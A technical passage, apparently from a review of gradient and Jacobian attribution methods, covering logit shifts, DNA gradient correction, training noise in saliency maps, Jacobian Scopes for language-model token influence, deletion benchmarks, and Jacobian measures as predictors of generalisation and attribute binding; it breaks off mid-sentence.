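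Each pixel corresponds to a column of the logit Jacobian, and the norm of that column covers all ten classes, not only the predicted one. Shah and colleagues did not rank pixels by this norm, but they did try the gradient of the loss, which combines the gradients of all the logits. DiffROAR was still negative below k = 30, so including more outputs may not be enough. The spectrum could be more useful for choosing between networks, because adversarial training limits how far a small change in the input can move the output, and the spectral norm measures that limit to first order.

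### Adding the same function to every logit

As the previous section noted, adding the same number to every logit changes no probability. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, let that number depend on the input. Let the logits be z₁(x), z₂(x), … and let g(x) be any differentiable function. The softmax probability of class i becomes

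exp(zᵢ + g) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ + g) = exp(g) exp(zᵢ) / (exp(g) Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ),

as before. But the gradient of zᵢ has changed from ∇zᵢ to ∇zᵢ + ∇g, and g is arbitrary. One can therefore give a classifier almost any logit gradient without altering a single prediction.

Take a classifier with two inputs and the logits x₁ and 0, and add g = 100x₂ to both:

| | Original | With 100x₂ added |
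|---|---|---|
| Logits | x₁ and 0 | x₁ + 100x₂ and 100x₂ |
| Gradient of the first logit | (1, 0) | (1, 100) |
| Singular values of the logit Jacobian | 1, 0 | 141.4, 0.71 |
| The same, after subtracting the mean logit | 0.71, 0 | 0.71, 0 |
| Singular values of the probability Jacobian at x₁ = 0 | 0.35, 0 | 0.35, 0 |

The second input has no effect on the probabilities, yet after the addition it dominates both the gradient and the spectrum of the logits. The problem can be detected from the singular vectors, because the largest singular value now belongs to an output direction close to (1, 1)/√2. Moving along (1, 1)/√2 raises both logits equally, which leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. Subtracting the mean logit before differentiating, or differentiating the difference between the two logits, removes the problem.

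The Jacobian of the probabilities and the gradient of the loss are also unaffected, because the probabilities do not change. Both still shrink when the network is confident. Srinivas and Fleuret point out that tiny, rapid oscillations, like those of x + 0.01 sin(1000x), can still distort the loss gradient.

In a language model with latent vector y, adding one vector u to every row of the unembedding matrix W adds u·y to every logit. The next-token probabilities stay the same, but the gradient of the logit for "table" changes by uᵀJ. So although the gradient of a logit does not depend on the coordinates chosen for y, it does depend on a shift common to all logits, which the model's predictions do not determine. The gradient of the difference between the logits for "table" and "chair" depends on neither the coordinates nor the shift.

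Srinivas and Fleuret prove the effect of the shift without an experiment. Their proof doesn't explain why logit gradients often look sensible even though they can be arbitrary. They hypothesize that the logits also act as a rough model of what images of each class look like. A logit's gradient would then point towards images that are more typical of the class, whether or not that helps tell the classes apart.

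To test this, they trained networks on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, with penalties that brought the implicit image model closer to the data or pushed it away. They then replaced the pixels with the smallest gradients by the image's mean value and measured how much accuracy fell. It fell less in networks with a better image model. A simple penalty on the gradient's norm also worked well, but it lowered accuracy by 1.4 percentage points from a baseline of 78.0%.

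In the most telling test, gradients from the two improved networks were better than the ordinary network's own gradients at finding pixels that the ordinary network could do without. This suggests that a good-looking gradient map describes the images more than the network it came from.

The shift cannot fully explain the negative DiffROAR scores, because Shah and colleagues also found negative scores with the loss gradient, which the shift does not affect.

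### Gradients that point away from the data

Genomics networks usually represent each DNA letter by four numbers, one each for A, C, G and T, with a 1 for the letter present and 0 for the others. The four numbers always sum to 1, so all possible inputs at a position lie on a simplex, a flat surface in four-dimensional space. Training determines the network's behaviour near this surface. There are no data away from it, so the function can take any values there without affecting test accuracy.

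Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo (2023), in *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics*, argue that part of the gradient therefore consists of noise, and remove it by projection. The unit vector perpendicular to the surface is n = (1, 1, 1, 1)/2. Subtracting the part of the gradient G that lies along n gives

G − (G·n)n,

and each entry of (G·n)n is the average of the four entries of G. The correction thus amounts to subtracting the mean at each position. If G = (5, 3, 3, 1), the mean is 3 and the corrected gradient is (2, 0, 0, −2). Its norm falls from 6.6 to 2.8, because the original pointed about 65 degrees away from the surface. The estimated effect of replacing A with T is 1 − 5 = −4 before the correction and −2 − 2 = −4 after it. The noise affects gradient norms and the scores of single letters, but not first-order comparisons between letters.

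Majdandzic and colleagues tested the correction with 20,000 artificial sequences of 200 letters, in which the label depended on inserted motifs, short patterns to which particular proteins bind. They trained each network 50 times from different random starting weights. The correction consistently brought the gradient maps closer to the true motif positions on all three of their similarity measures. It also helped three other gradient-based methods. They say it is no "magic bullet", since it removes only this one source of noise, and the change in individual sequences could be slight.

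In their artificial data, the angle between the gradient and the surface exceeded 60 degrees at 5–15 per cent of positions, 45 degrees at 10–20 per cent, and 30 degrees at 20–40 per cent. A vector of four numbers pointing in a random direction would exceed these angles about 6, 18 and 39 per cent of the time. By this comparison, training had done little to suppress the part of the gradient that points off the surface, where no real sequence lies.

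The Jacobian spectrum has the same defect because it includes every input direction, even unreachable ones. A large singular value may belong to a direction close to n, and this can be seen only by examining the singular vector. Projecting the Jacobian onto the surface before computing the singular values solves the problem for DNA.

The same concern applies to language models, where it is harder to correct. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives 50,000 isolated points in a space of perhaps 4,096 dimensions. Input embeddings from real text are always at one of these points, so training never tested the model in most of the directions that the gradient norm covers. But the embeddings can span all 4,096 dimensions, leaving no lower-dimensional plane to project the gradient onto. Gradients can still estimate the effect of particular token swaps, but these estimates assume that the function behaves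 regularly along the line between the two tokens. The DNA correction makes a similar assumption, since real sequences occupy only the corners of the simplex. Replacing one letter or token with another and running the network again avoids the issue.

### The same network trained thirty times

If a gradient map described the data, networks that learned the same task equally well should produce similar maps. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand tested this in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps* (2023) by training 30 copies of ResNet18 on photographs in ten classes, changing only the random starting weights and the random order of the training images. All reached between 87.4 and 89.1 per cent accuracy. For each test image, they averaged the 30 logit gradients and divided the norm of that average by the norm of the pixel-by-pixel standard deviations.

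This signal-to-noise ratio was 0.59, so the part that differed between networks was about 70 per cent larger than the part they shared. If the differences are independent, the gradient maps of two such networks have a cosine similarity of about 0.26, where 1 means identical directions. In separate experiments with small networks, greater depth lowered the ratio and greater width raised it. Averaging over 30 networks raises the ratio about 5.5-fold but requires training all 30.

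Shah and colleagues had earlier concluded that random initialisation plays little role, because the gradients of a network before and after training were uncorrelated. The two findings are compatible, because the starting weights can determine which solution training reaches even if the final gradients do not resemble the initial ones. Woerl and colleagues also trained networks from identical starting weights, and the ratio rose only from 0.69 to 0.83. By these figures, the noise variance relative to the signal fell by about 30 per cent, so most of the variation comes from the random choices made during training.

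The logit shift may also contribute. Under plain gradient descent, the updates to the rows of a classifier's final weight matrix sum to zero, because the predicted probabilities and the correct ones both sum to 1. The average row therefore keeps its random starting value and adds a random function of the last latent vector to every logit. Woerl and colleagues measured gradients of single logits, so this harmless shift counts as noise in their ratio. It is not known how much of the noise comes from the shift, but this could be tested by measuring gradients of logit differences.

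Each network's gradient may still be correct, because thirty networks can reach the same accuracy by using different features, and their gradients should then differ. The finding matters most to someone who wants to learn about the data, such as which parts of a tissue sample predict a disease. Singular values might well be more similar across the networks because they do not depend on direction, but for the same reason they could not show that the networks are sensitive to the same pixels.

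### Smoothing the gradient or the network

Gradient maps of images tend to look grainy. A popular remedy, SmoothGrad, averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the image. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues, 2025) traces much of the grain to the network itself. Most image networks use ReLU, max(0, x), whose derivative jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. Thousands of these jumps make the network's output change sharply, so its gradient varies sharply from pixel to pixel.

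They measured the grain by splitting a gradient map into waves of different spatial frequencies and averaging the frequencies, weighted by power. (Their "power spectrum" refers to these waves, not to singular values.) They then trained networks with smoothed versions of ReLU, ranging from very smooth to nearly the original. On three image datasets, one of them at two resolutions, the average frequency rose as the function approached ReLU.

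SmoothGrad and the smoothed ReLU apply the same mathematical operation, SmoothGrad after training and the smoothed ReLU before it. Averaging gradients over normally distributed noise gives the exact gradient of a blurred version of the network, not of the network that made the prediction. Mehrpanah and colleagues call the resulting difference in average frequency the explanation gap, and treat it as a tradeoff for a simpler map. Smoothing ReLU before training avoids this particular gap because the network itself then uses the smoother function, but it means deploying a different network.

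Smoother maps are not necessarily more reproducible. When Woerl and colleagues added SmoothGrad to integrated gradients, the signal-to-noise ratio for ResNet18 changed only from 0.70 to 0.68. In VGG19, replacing ReLU with a smooth alternative did not eliminate the variation in gradients between training runs.

Smoothing also changes the Jacobian spectrum. For two separate ReLUs with inputs of −0.1 and 0.1, the first is off and the second is on, so the Jacobian is diag(0, 1), with an effective rank of 1. Averaging the Jacobian over input noise with standard deviation 0.1 gives roughly diag(0.16, 0.84), with an effective rank of 1.36. The averaged matrix shows some response to the first input, although a very small change to that input has no effect. It is the better guide for changes of 0.1 or more, which can switch the first ReLU on.

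## Measuring the influence of each token in a language model

A language model gives a logit to every token in its vocabulary, which often holds more than 100,000 tokens. Before ranking the words of a prompt by influence, we have to choose which feature of the prediction the ranking should be about. Liu and colleagues propose three choices, which they call Jacobian Scopes. All three score token t by the gradient norm ‖vᵀJₜ‖, where Jₜ is the Jacobian of the final latent vector y with respect to that token's embedding. They differ only in the direction v:

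| Score | Direction v | Feature of the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic | the target token's row of the unembedding matrix W | the target token's logit |
| Temperature | y/‖y‖ | the length of y, which affects confidence |
| Fisher | the direction in which a change of y most affects the probabilities | the predicted distribution as a whole |

### The logit of one token

The Semantic score is the norm of the gradient of one logit. Liu and colleagues illustrate it with Meta's LLaMA-3.2 1B. In a prompt about a person's politics, "Columbia" had the most influence on the logit of "liberal", and "the South" on the logit of "conservative". They read this as a sign of possible political bias. In a prompt instructing an assistant, "deceive" had the most influence on the logit of "truthful", and "argue" on that of "nice".

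A norm has no sign, so the map does not show whether "Columbia" raises or lowers the logit of "liberal". The score also follows the logit rather than the probability. Since log pᵢ = zᵢ − log(exp z₁ + exp z₂ + …), the gradient of the log-probability of token i is

(wᵢ − μ)ᵀJₜ,

where wᵢ is the token's row of W and μ is the average row, weighted by probability. The Semantic score uses wᵢ without subtracting μ, so it includes any shift common to all logits, the ambiguity that Srinivas and Fleuret found in image classifiers.

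### The length of the latent vector as confidence

The logits are z = Wy. If ŷ = y/‖y‖ is the direction of y, then

z = ‖y‖ Wŷ,

so making y longer without turning it multiplies every logit by the same factor. Suppose a model has two tokens in its vocabulary and Wŷ = (1, 0). If y has length 1, the first token has a probability of 0.73. If y has length 3, the probability is 0.95. In physics, a factor that sharpens a distribution in this way is an inverse temperature, hence the name of the score. Liu and colleagues write β for ‖y‖ and show that the entropy of the prediction changes at a rate of −β times the variance of the entries of Wŷ, weighted by probability. Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are, so a longer y always means a more concentrated prediction, unless all the tokens with any probability have equal logits.

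The relation is especially simple when a model predicts a number and its probabilities form a bell curve. If the entry of Wŷ for the number n is −b(n − m)² + c, with b > 0, then the probability of n is proportional to exp(−βb(n − m)²), which is a normal distribution with mean m and variance 1/(2βb). Doubling the length of y halves the variance.

The Temperature score holds the direction of y fixed, but the centre m and the factor b depend on that direction. A word that moves the predicted number from 84 to 70 without changing ‖y‖ has a Temperature score of zero. The score covers only one way the predicted distribution can change, although Liu and colleagues sometimes describe it as covering the whole distribution.

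### Weighing output directions by their effect on the prediction

The Fisher score starts from the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures the difference between two predictions. The KL divergence from a distribution p to a distribution q is the sum of pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ) over all tokens. It is zero if the two are identical and positive otherwise. For p = (0.5, 0.5) and q = (0.6, 0.4), it is 0.0204.

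Suppose a small change to an embedding changes each logit zᵢ by ηᵢ, turning p into q. Substituting the softmax formula into the KL divergence gives

KL = log(p₁ exp η₁ + p₂ exp η₂ + …) − (p₁η₁ + p₂η₂ + …).

When we expand this for small η, the terms in η cancel, and the first terms that remain are

½[(p₁η₁² + p₂η₂² + …) − (p₁η₁ + p₂η₂ + …)²].

The bracketed term is the probability-weighted variance of the logit changes. In the example, raising the first logit by 0.405 raises its probability from 0.5 to 0.6, and half the variance is 0.0206, close to the exact value of 0.0204. Adding the same amount to every logit gives zero variance, which is correct because the probabilities don't change.

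To first order, a change δ in the embedding changes the logits by η = WJₜδ. The KL divergence is then approximately

½ δᵀ(JₜᵀFJₜ)δ, with F = Wᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)W.

F is the Fisher information matrix of the prediction with respect to y. It measures how much the probabilities change when y moves slightly in any direction. Multiplying F by Jₜ on both sides, which is called pulling back, gives the corresponding matrix for moves of the embedding. This second-order expansion requires only first derivatives of the network. The network's curvature adds terms in δ² to η, but because the terms linear in η have cancelled, curvature affects the KL divergence only from the third order on.

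For a random δ of length ε in d dimensions, the average KL divergence is ε²/(2d) times the trace of JₜᵀFJₜ. Liu and colleagues call this trace the total information at token t. It equals the probability-weighted average over the vocabulary of ‖(wᵢ − μ)ᵀJₜ‖², the squared norm of the gradient of vocabulary token i's log-probability.

If F were the identity matrix, the total information would be the squared Frobenius norm of Jₜ, which counts all directions of y equally. The two words' Jacobians, diag(5, 0) and diag(3, 4), both have a Frobenius norm of 5. Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens, with logits y₁ and 0. At y₁ = 0, each token has a probability of 0.5 and F is diag(0.25, 0), so the total information is 6.25 for the first word and 2.25 for the second. If the logits are instead y₂ and 0, with y₂ = 0, the totals are 0 and 4. Each Jacobian has the same singular values in both cases, so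 the singular values cannot reflect this difference.

Calculating the total information exactly can take d backward passes. F has perpendicular eigenvectors u₁, u₂, …, with eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ …, and

trace of JₜᵀFJₜ = λ₁‖u₁ᵀJₜ‖² + λ₂‖u₂ᵀJₜ‖² + …

An earlier version of *Jacobian Scopes* used the whole trace as the Fisher score. The current version keeps only ‖u₁ᵀJₜ‖, which needs one backward pass once u₁ is known. It drops λ₁ because that number is the same for every token in the prompt.

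Across 1,000 passages, the first eigenvalue made up about 37 per cent of the trace of F in LLaMA-3.2 1B, and the first ten made up about 65 per cent. It took more than about 1,000 eigenvalues to approach 100 per cent. Using only the first eigenvector therefore omits about 63 per cent of the trace. The omitted share of a particular token's total information could be larger or smaller, because it also depends on Jₜ.

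Unlike the full trace, the shortcut also depends on the coordinates used for y. Replacing y with Ay and W with WA⁻¹ changes no prediction and leaves JₜᵀFJₜ the same, but it can change which direction is u₁. For example, if F = diag(4, 1), two words with Jacobians diag(5, 0) and diag(3, 4) have Fisher scores of 5 and 3. Shrinking y₂ tenfold and making the second column of W ten times larger changes F to diag(4, 100) and the scores to 0 and 0.4. This reverses the ranking, although the total information stays at 100 and 52. The Fisher score is well defined for one trained model because its coordinates are fixed, but scores are harder to compare between models.

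### Examples from translation and time series

Translation is a rough check on influence maps, because we usually know which source word corresponds to a translated one. In examples with LLaMA-3.2 1B, Liu and colleagues found that the Fisher score traced each translated word mainly to its counterpart. The Italian "ricercatori" depended most on "researchers", and the German "Zuschreibung" on "attribution". The Temperature maps of the same sentences also highlighted these words, but assigned more influence to the surrounding text. This comparison used the earlier Fisher score with the full trace, which took about a hundred times as long to compute for one sentence.

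When LLaMA-3.2 translated Dante's *Inferno*, the word "world" depended mostly on the Italian "mondo", but a word often has no single counterpart. In a phrase that literally means "I pray thee to bring me to another's mind", the influence was spread over several Italian words. The model's probabilities there were also spread over several possible next words, since English allows more than one wording.

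The Temperature score was more useful for series of numbers. Liu and colleagues gave LLaMA-3.2 1B values from the Lorenz system, a set of equations from atmospheric science whose solutions never repeat exactly. They wrote the values as two-digit numbers separated by commas, and each number was a single token. At one point the correct next number was 84, but the prediction was a bell curve over about 20 number tokens. The gradient of the "84" logit describes only one of these tokens, and Liu and colleagues found its map misleading as an explanation of the forecast. The Temperature map highlighted earlier parts of the series that resembled the part just before the prediction.

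Liu and colleagues see this as support for a conjecture that language models continue such series by finding the best match in the past and copying what followed. The map is consistent with copying, but it shows only which numbers affect the model's confidence, not how the model uses them. In a random walk, where the past holds no useful patterns, recent numbers generally had more influence. Some older stretches still stood out, and Liu and colleagues suggest that the model treats chance resemblances as meaningful.

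On the Lorenz series, the Fisher score was low for early numbers. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because the score covers the entire vocabulary, including words unrelated to the series. But F weights each token by its probability, so words with almost no probability contribute almost nothing. Another possible explanation is that the Fisher score also responds to shifts in the centre of the bell curve, which may depend more on recent numbers.

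Each of these maps comes from a single prompt. They show that the three scores can differ in an understandable way, but not how often a score identifies the right words.

### Integrated Gradients and nearly empty prompts

Integrated Gradients addresses saturation by averaging gradients along a path from a baseline input to the actual input. For a language model, a simple baseline is a prompt whose embeddings are all zero. The path multiplies every embedding by a number α that rises from 0 to 1. The method averages the gradient of the target logit over α and multiplies the average, coordinate by coordinate, by the actual embedding. The results for all tokens and coordinates add up to the logit at the actual prompt minus the logit at the baseline.

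Liu and colleagues took the norm of these numbers for each token to make them comparable with the Semantic score. The norms no longer add up to the difference, because a token whose numbers are 3 and −3 adds nothing to the logit in total but has a norm of 4.2. In the prompt about politics, the method assigned so much influence to early tokens that "Columbia" no longer stood out.

They traced this to the start of the path. Attention layers combine the vectors at earlier positions using weights that sum to 1, and many language models place much of this weight on the first few tokens, whatever those tokens are, a pattern called an attention sink. When α was about 0.01, the gradient was concentrated on the earliest tokens and fell roughly exponentially along the prompt. The gradients at this α were also large, so they dominated the average. At intermediate values of α, function words such as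 "and" often ranked highest. The gradients matched those of the actual prompt only near α = 1.

Models are not trained on embeddings shrunk to a hundredth of their length, so they may not behave as they do on text. Normalisation may explain part of the gradient's size, because the same small change can turn a short vector more than a long one. Using real text as the baseline might reduce the distortion.

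Attention sinks affect Integrated Gradients, and Liu and colleagues also attribute higher Temperature scores at the first few tokens of a random walk to them. A high score for the first token of a prompt may therefore have little to do with the token's meaning.

### Deleting the highest-ranked tokens

Liu and colleagues used a deletion test to compare the scores over many examples. They ranked the tokens of a prompt by influence, replaced the top 5, 10 and 20 per cent, and recorded the change in the log-probability of the correct next token each time. They combined the three changes into one number, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). A more negative AOPC means that the replaced tokens mattered more to the prediction.

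They tested six models on 1,000 passages from each of two datasets. LAMBADA consists of story passages whose last word is hard to guess without reading the whole passage. IWSLT2017 consists of German sentences from talks with their English translations. The baselines were a random ranking, Integrated Gradients, and Input × Gradient, which multiplies the gradient by the embedding and takes the norm. These are the LAMBADA results when padding tokens, which models normally use to fill unused space, replaced the deleted ones:

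| Model | Random | Integrated Gradients | Input × Gradient | Semantic | Temperature | Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 1B | −0.41 | −1.36 | −1.61 | −1.63 | −1.69 | −1.69 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B | −0.34 | −0.77 | −1.32 | −1.35 | −1.35 | −1.37 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | −0.51 | −2.06 | −2.06 | −2.00 | −2.34 | −2.11 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | −0.54 | −1.80 | −1.81 | −1.73 | −2.24 | −1.86 |
| Gemma-3 1B | −0.63 | −0.81 | −0.80 | −0.80 | −0.81 | −0.80 |
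| Gemma-3 4B | −0.25 | −0.51 | −0.51 | −0.51 | −0.54 | −0.52 |

Every gradient-based ranking was better than a random one. On each model and dataset, one of the three Jacobian Scopes had or tied for the best result, but the lead over the baselines was often small. On Gemma-3 1B, the gradient methods' results were within 0.01 of one another, so the test hardly distinguishes them.

The main test replaced the tokens with zero vectors rather than padding. For each of the twelve combinations of model and dataset, Liu and colleagues compared the best Scope with the best baseline, passage by passage. The Scope was significantly better in ten combinations, by 0.03 to 0.16, and the difference was not significant in another. On Gemma-3 4B with translations, Integrated Gradients was better by 0.145. Liu and colleagues chose the best of three Scopes and the best of two gradient baselines using averages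 from the same benchmark, so the p-values are probably somewhat too low.

Integrated Gradients did much worse than Input × Gradient on LAMBADA with the LLaMA models, but the two were almost equal with Qwen and Gemma. The claim that it performs poorly on language models therefore seems too broad. The benchmark also sampled the path only in steps of 0.05 from α = 0.05 to 1, which skips the region around 0.01 where the early tokens dominated most. Integrated Gradients may also have an advantage when tokens are deleted by setting their embeddings to zero, because its path starts from zero embeddings. On Gemma-3 4B with translations, it lost its lead when padding replaced the zeros.

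AOPC measures how much probability the correct token loses when words are deleted. The Temperature score does not use the correct token, yet it outperformed the Semantic score, which does, on LAMBADA with Qwen2.5 3B (−2.24 against −1.73). Deleting words that support the model's confidence in general may damage almost any prediction. If so, a good AOPC does not show that the Semantic score finds the words that favour one particular answer. A more specific test would check whether deleting a word lowers the correct answer's logit more than the logits of competing answers.

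In the closest comparison between one projection and the whole Jacobian, Liu and colleagues extended the Fisher score on LLaMA-3.2 1B from one eigenvector of F to 4, 16, 64 and 256. The AOPC on LAMBADA improved only marginally, while the number of backward passes grew in proportion to the number of eigenvectors. One well-chosen direction therefore seems to rank tokens in short passages nearly as well as hundreds do. Their benchmark does not include rankings by the spectral or Frobenius norm of Jₜ, and they leave the Jacobian spectrum to future work.

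### Limits of a local score

Liu and colleagues argue that the deletion tests support first-order sensitivity as a reliable proxy for a token's causal relevance. Deleting a token is a large change, so it is notable that a measure based on very small changes predicts its effects at all. But the tests average over many passages and delete tokens in groups, so a ranking can do well on them and still miss an important word in a given prompt.

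A gradient can miss a token's influence because of saturation. If a prompt mentions a clue twice and either mention is enough, the model may behave like min(1, x₁ + x₂) at (1, 1), where the gradients for both mentions are zero. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Maliha and colleagues, 2026) also argues that linear approximations miss much of the causal and semantic complexity of models that generate text one token at a time. It adds the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which can capture interactions that a gradient misses. But the second derivatives of min(1, x₁ + x₂) are also zero at (1, 1), so the Hessian at that point alone would not show the influence of either mention.

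The scores also treat the model as a single function from embeddings to y, so Jₜ adds up a token's effects on y through all paths in the model. If a small change to the token raises a logit by 3 through one path and lowers it by 3 through another, the total derivative in that direction is zero, although both paths depend on the token. Finding such paths requires examining the model's internal computation. Circuit tracing follows the intermediate steps of a computation, and activation patching replaces an internal vector with one from another run and measures the effect on the output.

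The most direct way to test a claim about a particular word's influence is to change the word. To test whether "Columbia" makes "liberal" more likely, one can replace "Columbia" with the names of other universities and compare the probabilities of "liberal". This would also show whether "Columbia" raises or lowers the probability, which the gradient norm does not.

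## Comparing Jacobian measures with what models can do

Deletion tests check a measure on one prompt at a time. We can also calculate a measure for many networks, or for many answers, and see whether it rises or falls with performance. A strong correlation can make the measure a useful predictor, but it does not show that the measured property causes better or worse performance, because networks also differ in architecture, size and training.

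### Jacobian norms and generalisation

In the best-known study of this kind, Novak and colleagues investigated why large networks often classify new images better than small ones, even when both fit the training images perfectly. In their largest experiment, they trained more than 335,000 fully connected networks with randomly chosen settings on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and compared their generalisation gaps (training accuracy minus test accuracy). Among the networks that fit the training images almost perfectly, those with a smaller Frobenius norm of the probability Jacobian, averaged over test images, tended to have a smaller gap.

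They also compared pairs of networks that differed in a single setting, which rules out more alternative explanations. Both the gap and the norm tended to be smaller when they trained on true labels instead of random ones, added shifted and flipped copies of the training images, used ReLU instead of an activation function that levels off at both ends, or trained on small batches instead of the full dataset.

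Part of this relation may come from confidence. Novak and colleagues show that if the gradients of all the logits have similar lengths, the norm of the probability Jacobian's row for the correct class is roughly proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of that class. This is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at both p = 0.99 and p = 0.01. A confident mistake therefore gives as small a norm as a confident correct answer, which explains the tiny norms of some misclassified images. A network that is confident and right on most test images will also have a low average norm, even if its logits are as sensitive as another network's. This may be why the logit Jacobian was the weaker predictor. Comparing the norm with the network's average confidence would show how much sensitivity adds beyond confidence.

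Later studies mostly support a link between sensitivity and generalisation. *Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity* (2020) extended the work to convolutional networks and found that sensitivity to random input changes predicted test loss even before training. In *On progressive sharpening, flat minima and generalisation* (2023), MacDonald, Valmadre and Lucey compared the spectral norm of the input Jacobian with sharpness, which is how strongly the training loss curves when the weights change. They trained networks with various methods for limiting overfitting, and the spectral norm correlated better with the generalisation gap than sharpness did in every case.

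But a small norm does not always indicate good generalisation. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019) tested many measures on a large pool of models and found that many norm-based measures performed poorly or even correlated negatively with generalisation. These were mostly norms of the weights, so the finding does not contradict the results for input Jacobians.

### Effective rank and attribute binding

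Chung and Kim asked whether the spread of the singular values predicts a more specific ability of image encoders, representing which shape is where. In their attribute-binding task, a query image might show a red circle on the left and a green square on the right. The correct candidate then has a circle on the left and a square on the right, but in two other colours. Two of the three wrong candidates swap the shapes, and the third shows the same shape twice. The encoders received no training for the task. Over 500 trials, Chung and Kim counted how often the correct candidate's latent vector had the highest cosine similarity to the query's. Guessing would be correct 25 per cent of the time.

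They first tried three statistics of latent vectors that involve no derivatives. The participation ratio is the covariance version of effective rank. Global isotropy is the share of the variance that lies outside the single most variable direction, and local isotropy is the same share among an image's nearest neighbours. Across the 26 encoders, the correlations of these statistics with binding accuracy were 0.10, 0.11 and 0.02, respectively.

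The effective rank of the Jacobian had a correlation of 0.69 with binding. Chung and Kim estimated the rank from 32 random input directions on each of 100 photographs and averaged the results. With only 26 encoders, the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 0.41 to 0.85 for a correlation of 0.69, and about −0.30 to 0.47 for a correlation of 0.10. The latent statistics may therefore be moderately correlated with binding, but this sample is too small to detect it.

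A selection of the encoders shows how uneven the relation is:

| Encoder | Architecture | Training task | Effective rank | Binding accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow Twins | ResNet-50 | decorrelate the latent coordinates | 28.8 | 44.6 |
| VICReg | ResNet-50 | decorrelate the latent coordinates | 28.8 | 43.6 |
| SwAV | ResNet-50 | sort images into clusters | 29.9 | 34.0 |
| DINOv2 | ViT-B/14 | match the output of a teacher network | 24.2 | 30.2 |
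| MoCo v3 | ViT-B/16 | tell images apart | 16.3 | 22.4 |
| MAE | ViT-B/16 | fill in hidden parts of an image | 27.9 | 18.2 |
| ConvNeXt | Large | predict labels | 14.1 | 16.0 |
| CLIP | ViT-B/16 | match images with captions | 20.8 | 13.8 |

MAE has nearly the same effective rank as Barlow Twins but less than half its binding accuracy. A network can respond to many input directions without responding to the ones that matter for the task.

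Most of the binding scores are below chance. Guessing on 500 trials would usually give between 21 and 29 per cent, yet 18 of the encoders scored below this range, nine of them below 14 per cent. CLIP scored about 13 per cent, half the chance level, so it must be consistently biased towards wrong candidates, although Chung and Kim describe its results as near chance. Only the three ResNet-50s and one DINOv2 model scored above the range. Much of the correlation therefore concerns how strongly an encoder is biased towards wrong answers, which is not quite the same as how well it binds shapes to positions.

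Chung and Kim added a second predictor, a discrimination probe that tests whether one can tell from the similarity of two images that they have the same arrangement of shapes in different colours. Effective rank alone accounts for 47 per cent of the variance in binding accuracy, and the two predictors together account for 78 per cent. In leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each encoder's score from the other 25, the two together account for 71 per cent.

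Based on a calculation from the published scores, the discrimination probe alone has a correlation of 0.72 with binding, slightly higher than that of effective rank. This is not surprising, since the probe uses the same kind of images. Effective rank still adds information, because the two predictors correlate at only about 0.27.

### Architecture as an alternative explanation

The three encoders that do best at binding are the only ResNet-50s in the study, and they have the three highest effective ranks. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, while most of the others are vision transformers, which split an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens. Without the ResNets, the correlation falls from 0.69 to about 0.46 for the remaining 23 encoders, and the share of variance explained falls from 47 to about 21 per cent.

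Chung and Kim controlled for the length of the latent vector, which left the correlation at 0.69, and for the number of parameters, which reduced it to 0.54. They did not control for the difference between ResNets and transformers in this comparison. They also measured the effective rank of each architecture with random weights on images of random noise, and found no relation to binding (r = −0.16). So a high effective rank is not enough for binding, and architecture alone does not produce the correlation without training.

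Architecture could still matter, because training may preserve more of a ResNet's effective rank than a transformer's. The control also could not show larger differences between the untrained networks, because an estimate from 32 directions cannot exceed 32 and theirs averaged 30.9.

For trained encoders, the correlation on noise images was 0.62, which Chung and Kim take as support for the main result. But it falls to about 0.06 without the ResNets. The evidence from photographs is stronger, since some correlation remains there without the ResNets.

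Chung and Kim attribute the high effective ranks to the training task. The losses of Barlow Twins and VICReg penalise correlations between the coordinates of the latent vector. If small random changes to an image have covariance s²I, the latent vector varies, to first order, with covariance s²JJᵀ. If the loss makes the coordinates uncorrelated and gives them equal variance, this matrix is a multiple of the identity, so the singular values of J are all equal.

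The argument fits Barlow Twins less well than Chung and Kim suggest. The Barlow Twins loss compares the latent vectors of two separately altered copies of each image. If the alterations are independent, their first-order effects average to zero in the product of the two vectors. The covariance across different images remains, and it does not contain J. The argument also does not explain why SwAV has the highest effective rank, since SwAV has no penalty on correlated coordinates. Testing ResNet-50s trained on labels or captions would help separate the effects of architecture and training task.

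Chung and Kim avoided the problem of mixed architectures in a second experiment, which tested 13 versions of CLIP, all vision transformers. They used SugarCrepe, a set of 7,511 trials in which a model must choose between the correct caption for a photograph and a subtly wrong one. Effective rank again had a correlation of 0.69 with accuracy. The correlation rose to 0.70 after they controlled for the size of the transformer and its accuracy at classifying ordinary photographs. With the corresponding controls, classification accuracy had a correlation of only 0.34 with accuracy on SugarCrepe, which was not statistically significant. Thirteen related models are a small sample, but this is better evidence for effective rank than the comparison of all 26 encoders.

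Neither experiment includes a gradient norm or the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian. The baselines in the binding test measure how latent vectors scatter, so the results suggest that derivatives contain information that the scatter does not, but they do not show that effective rank predicts binding better than a norm would. The 32 estimated singular values would give an estimate of the Frobenius norm with almost no extra computation.

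One reason to expect a norm to do worse is that multiplying every latent vector by ten makes the norm ten times larger but changes neither the effective rank nor the cosine similarities that decide the binding task. A fair comparison should therefore divide the norm by some typical length of the latent vectors. Showing that a higher effective rank improves binding would also require an intervention, such as training the same architecture with and without a penalty on uneven singular values.

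### Attention spread and correct answers

Ostmeier and colleagues used a Jacobian to predict whether a language model's answer is correct. Their Jacobian covers only one step inside the model. An attention head gives each token it can read a score, and a softmax turns the scores into weights p₁, p₂, … that sum to 1. The derivative of the weights with respect to the scores is

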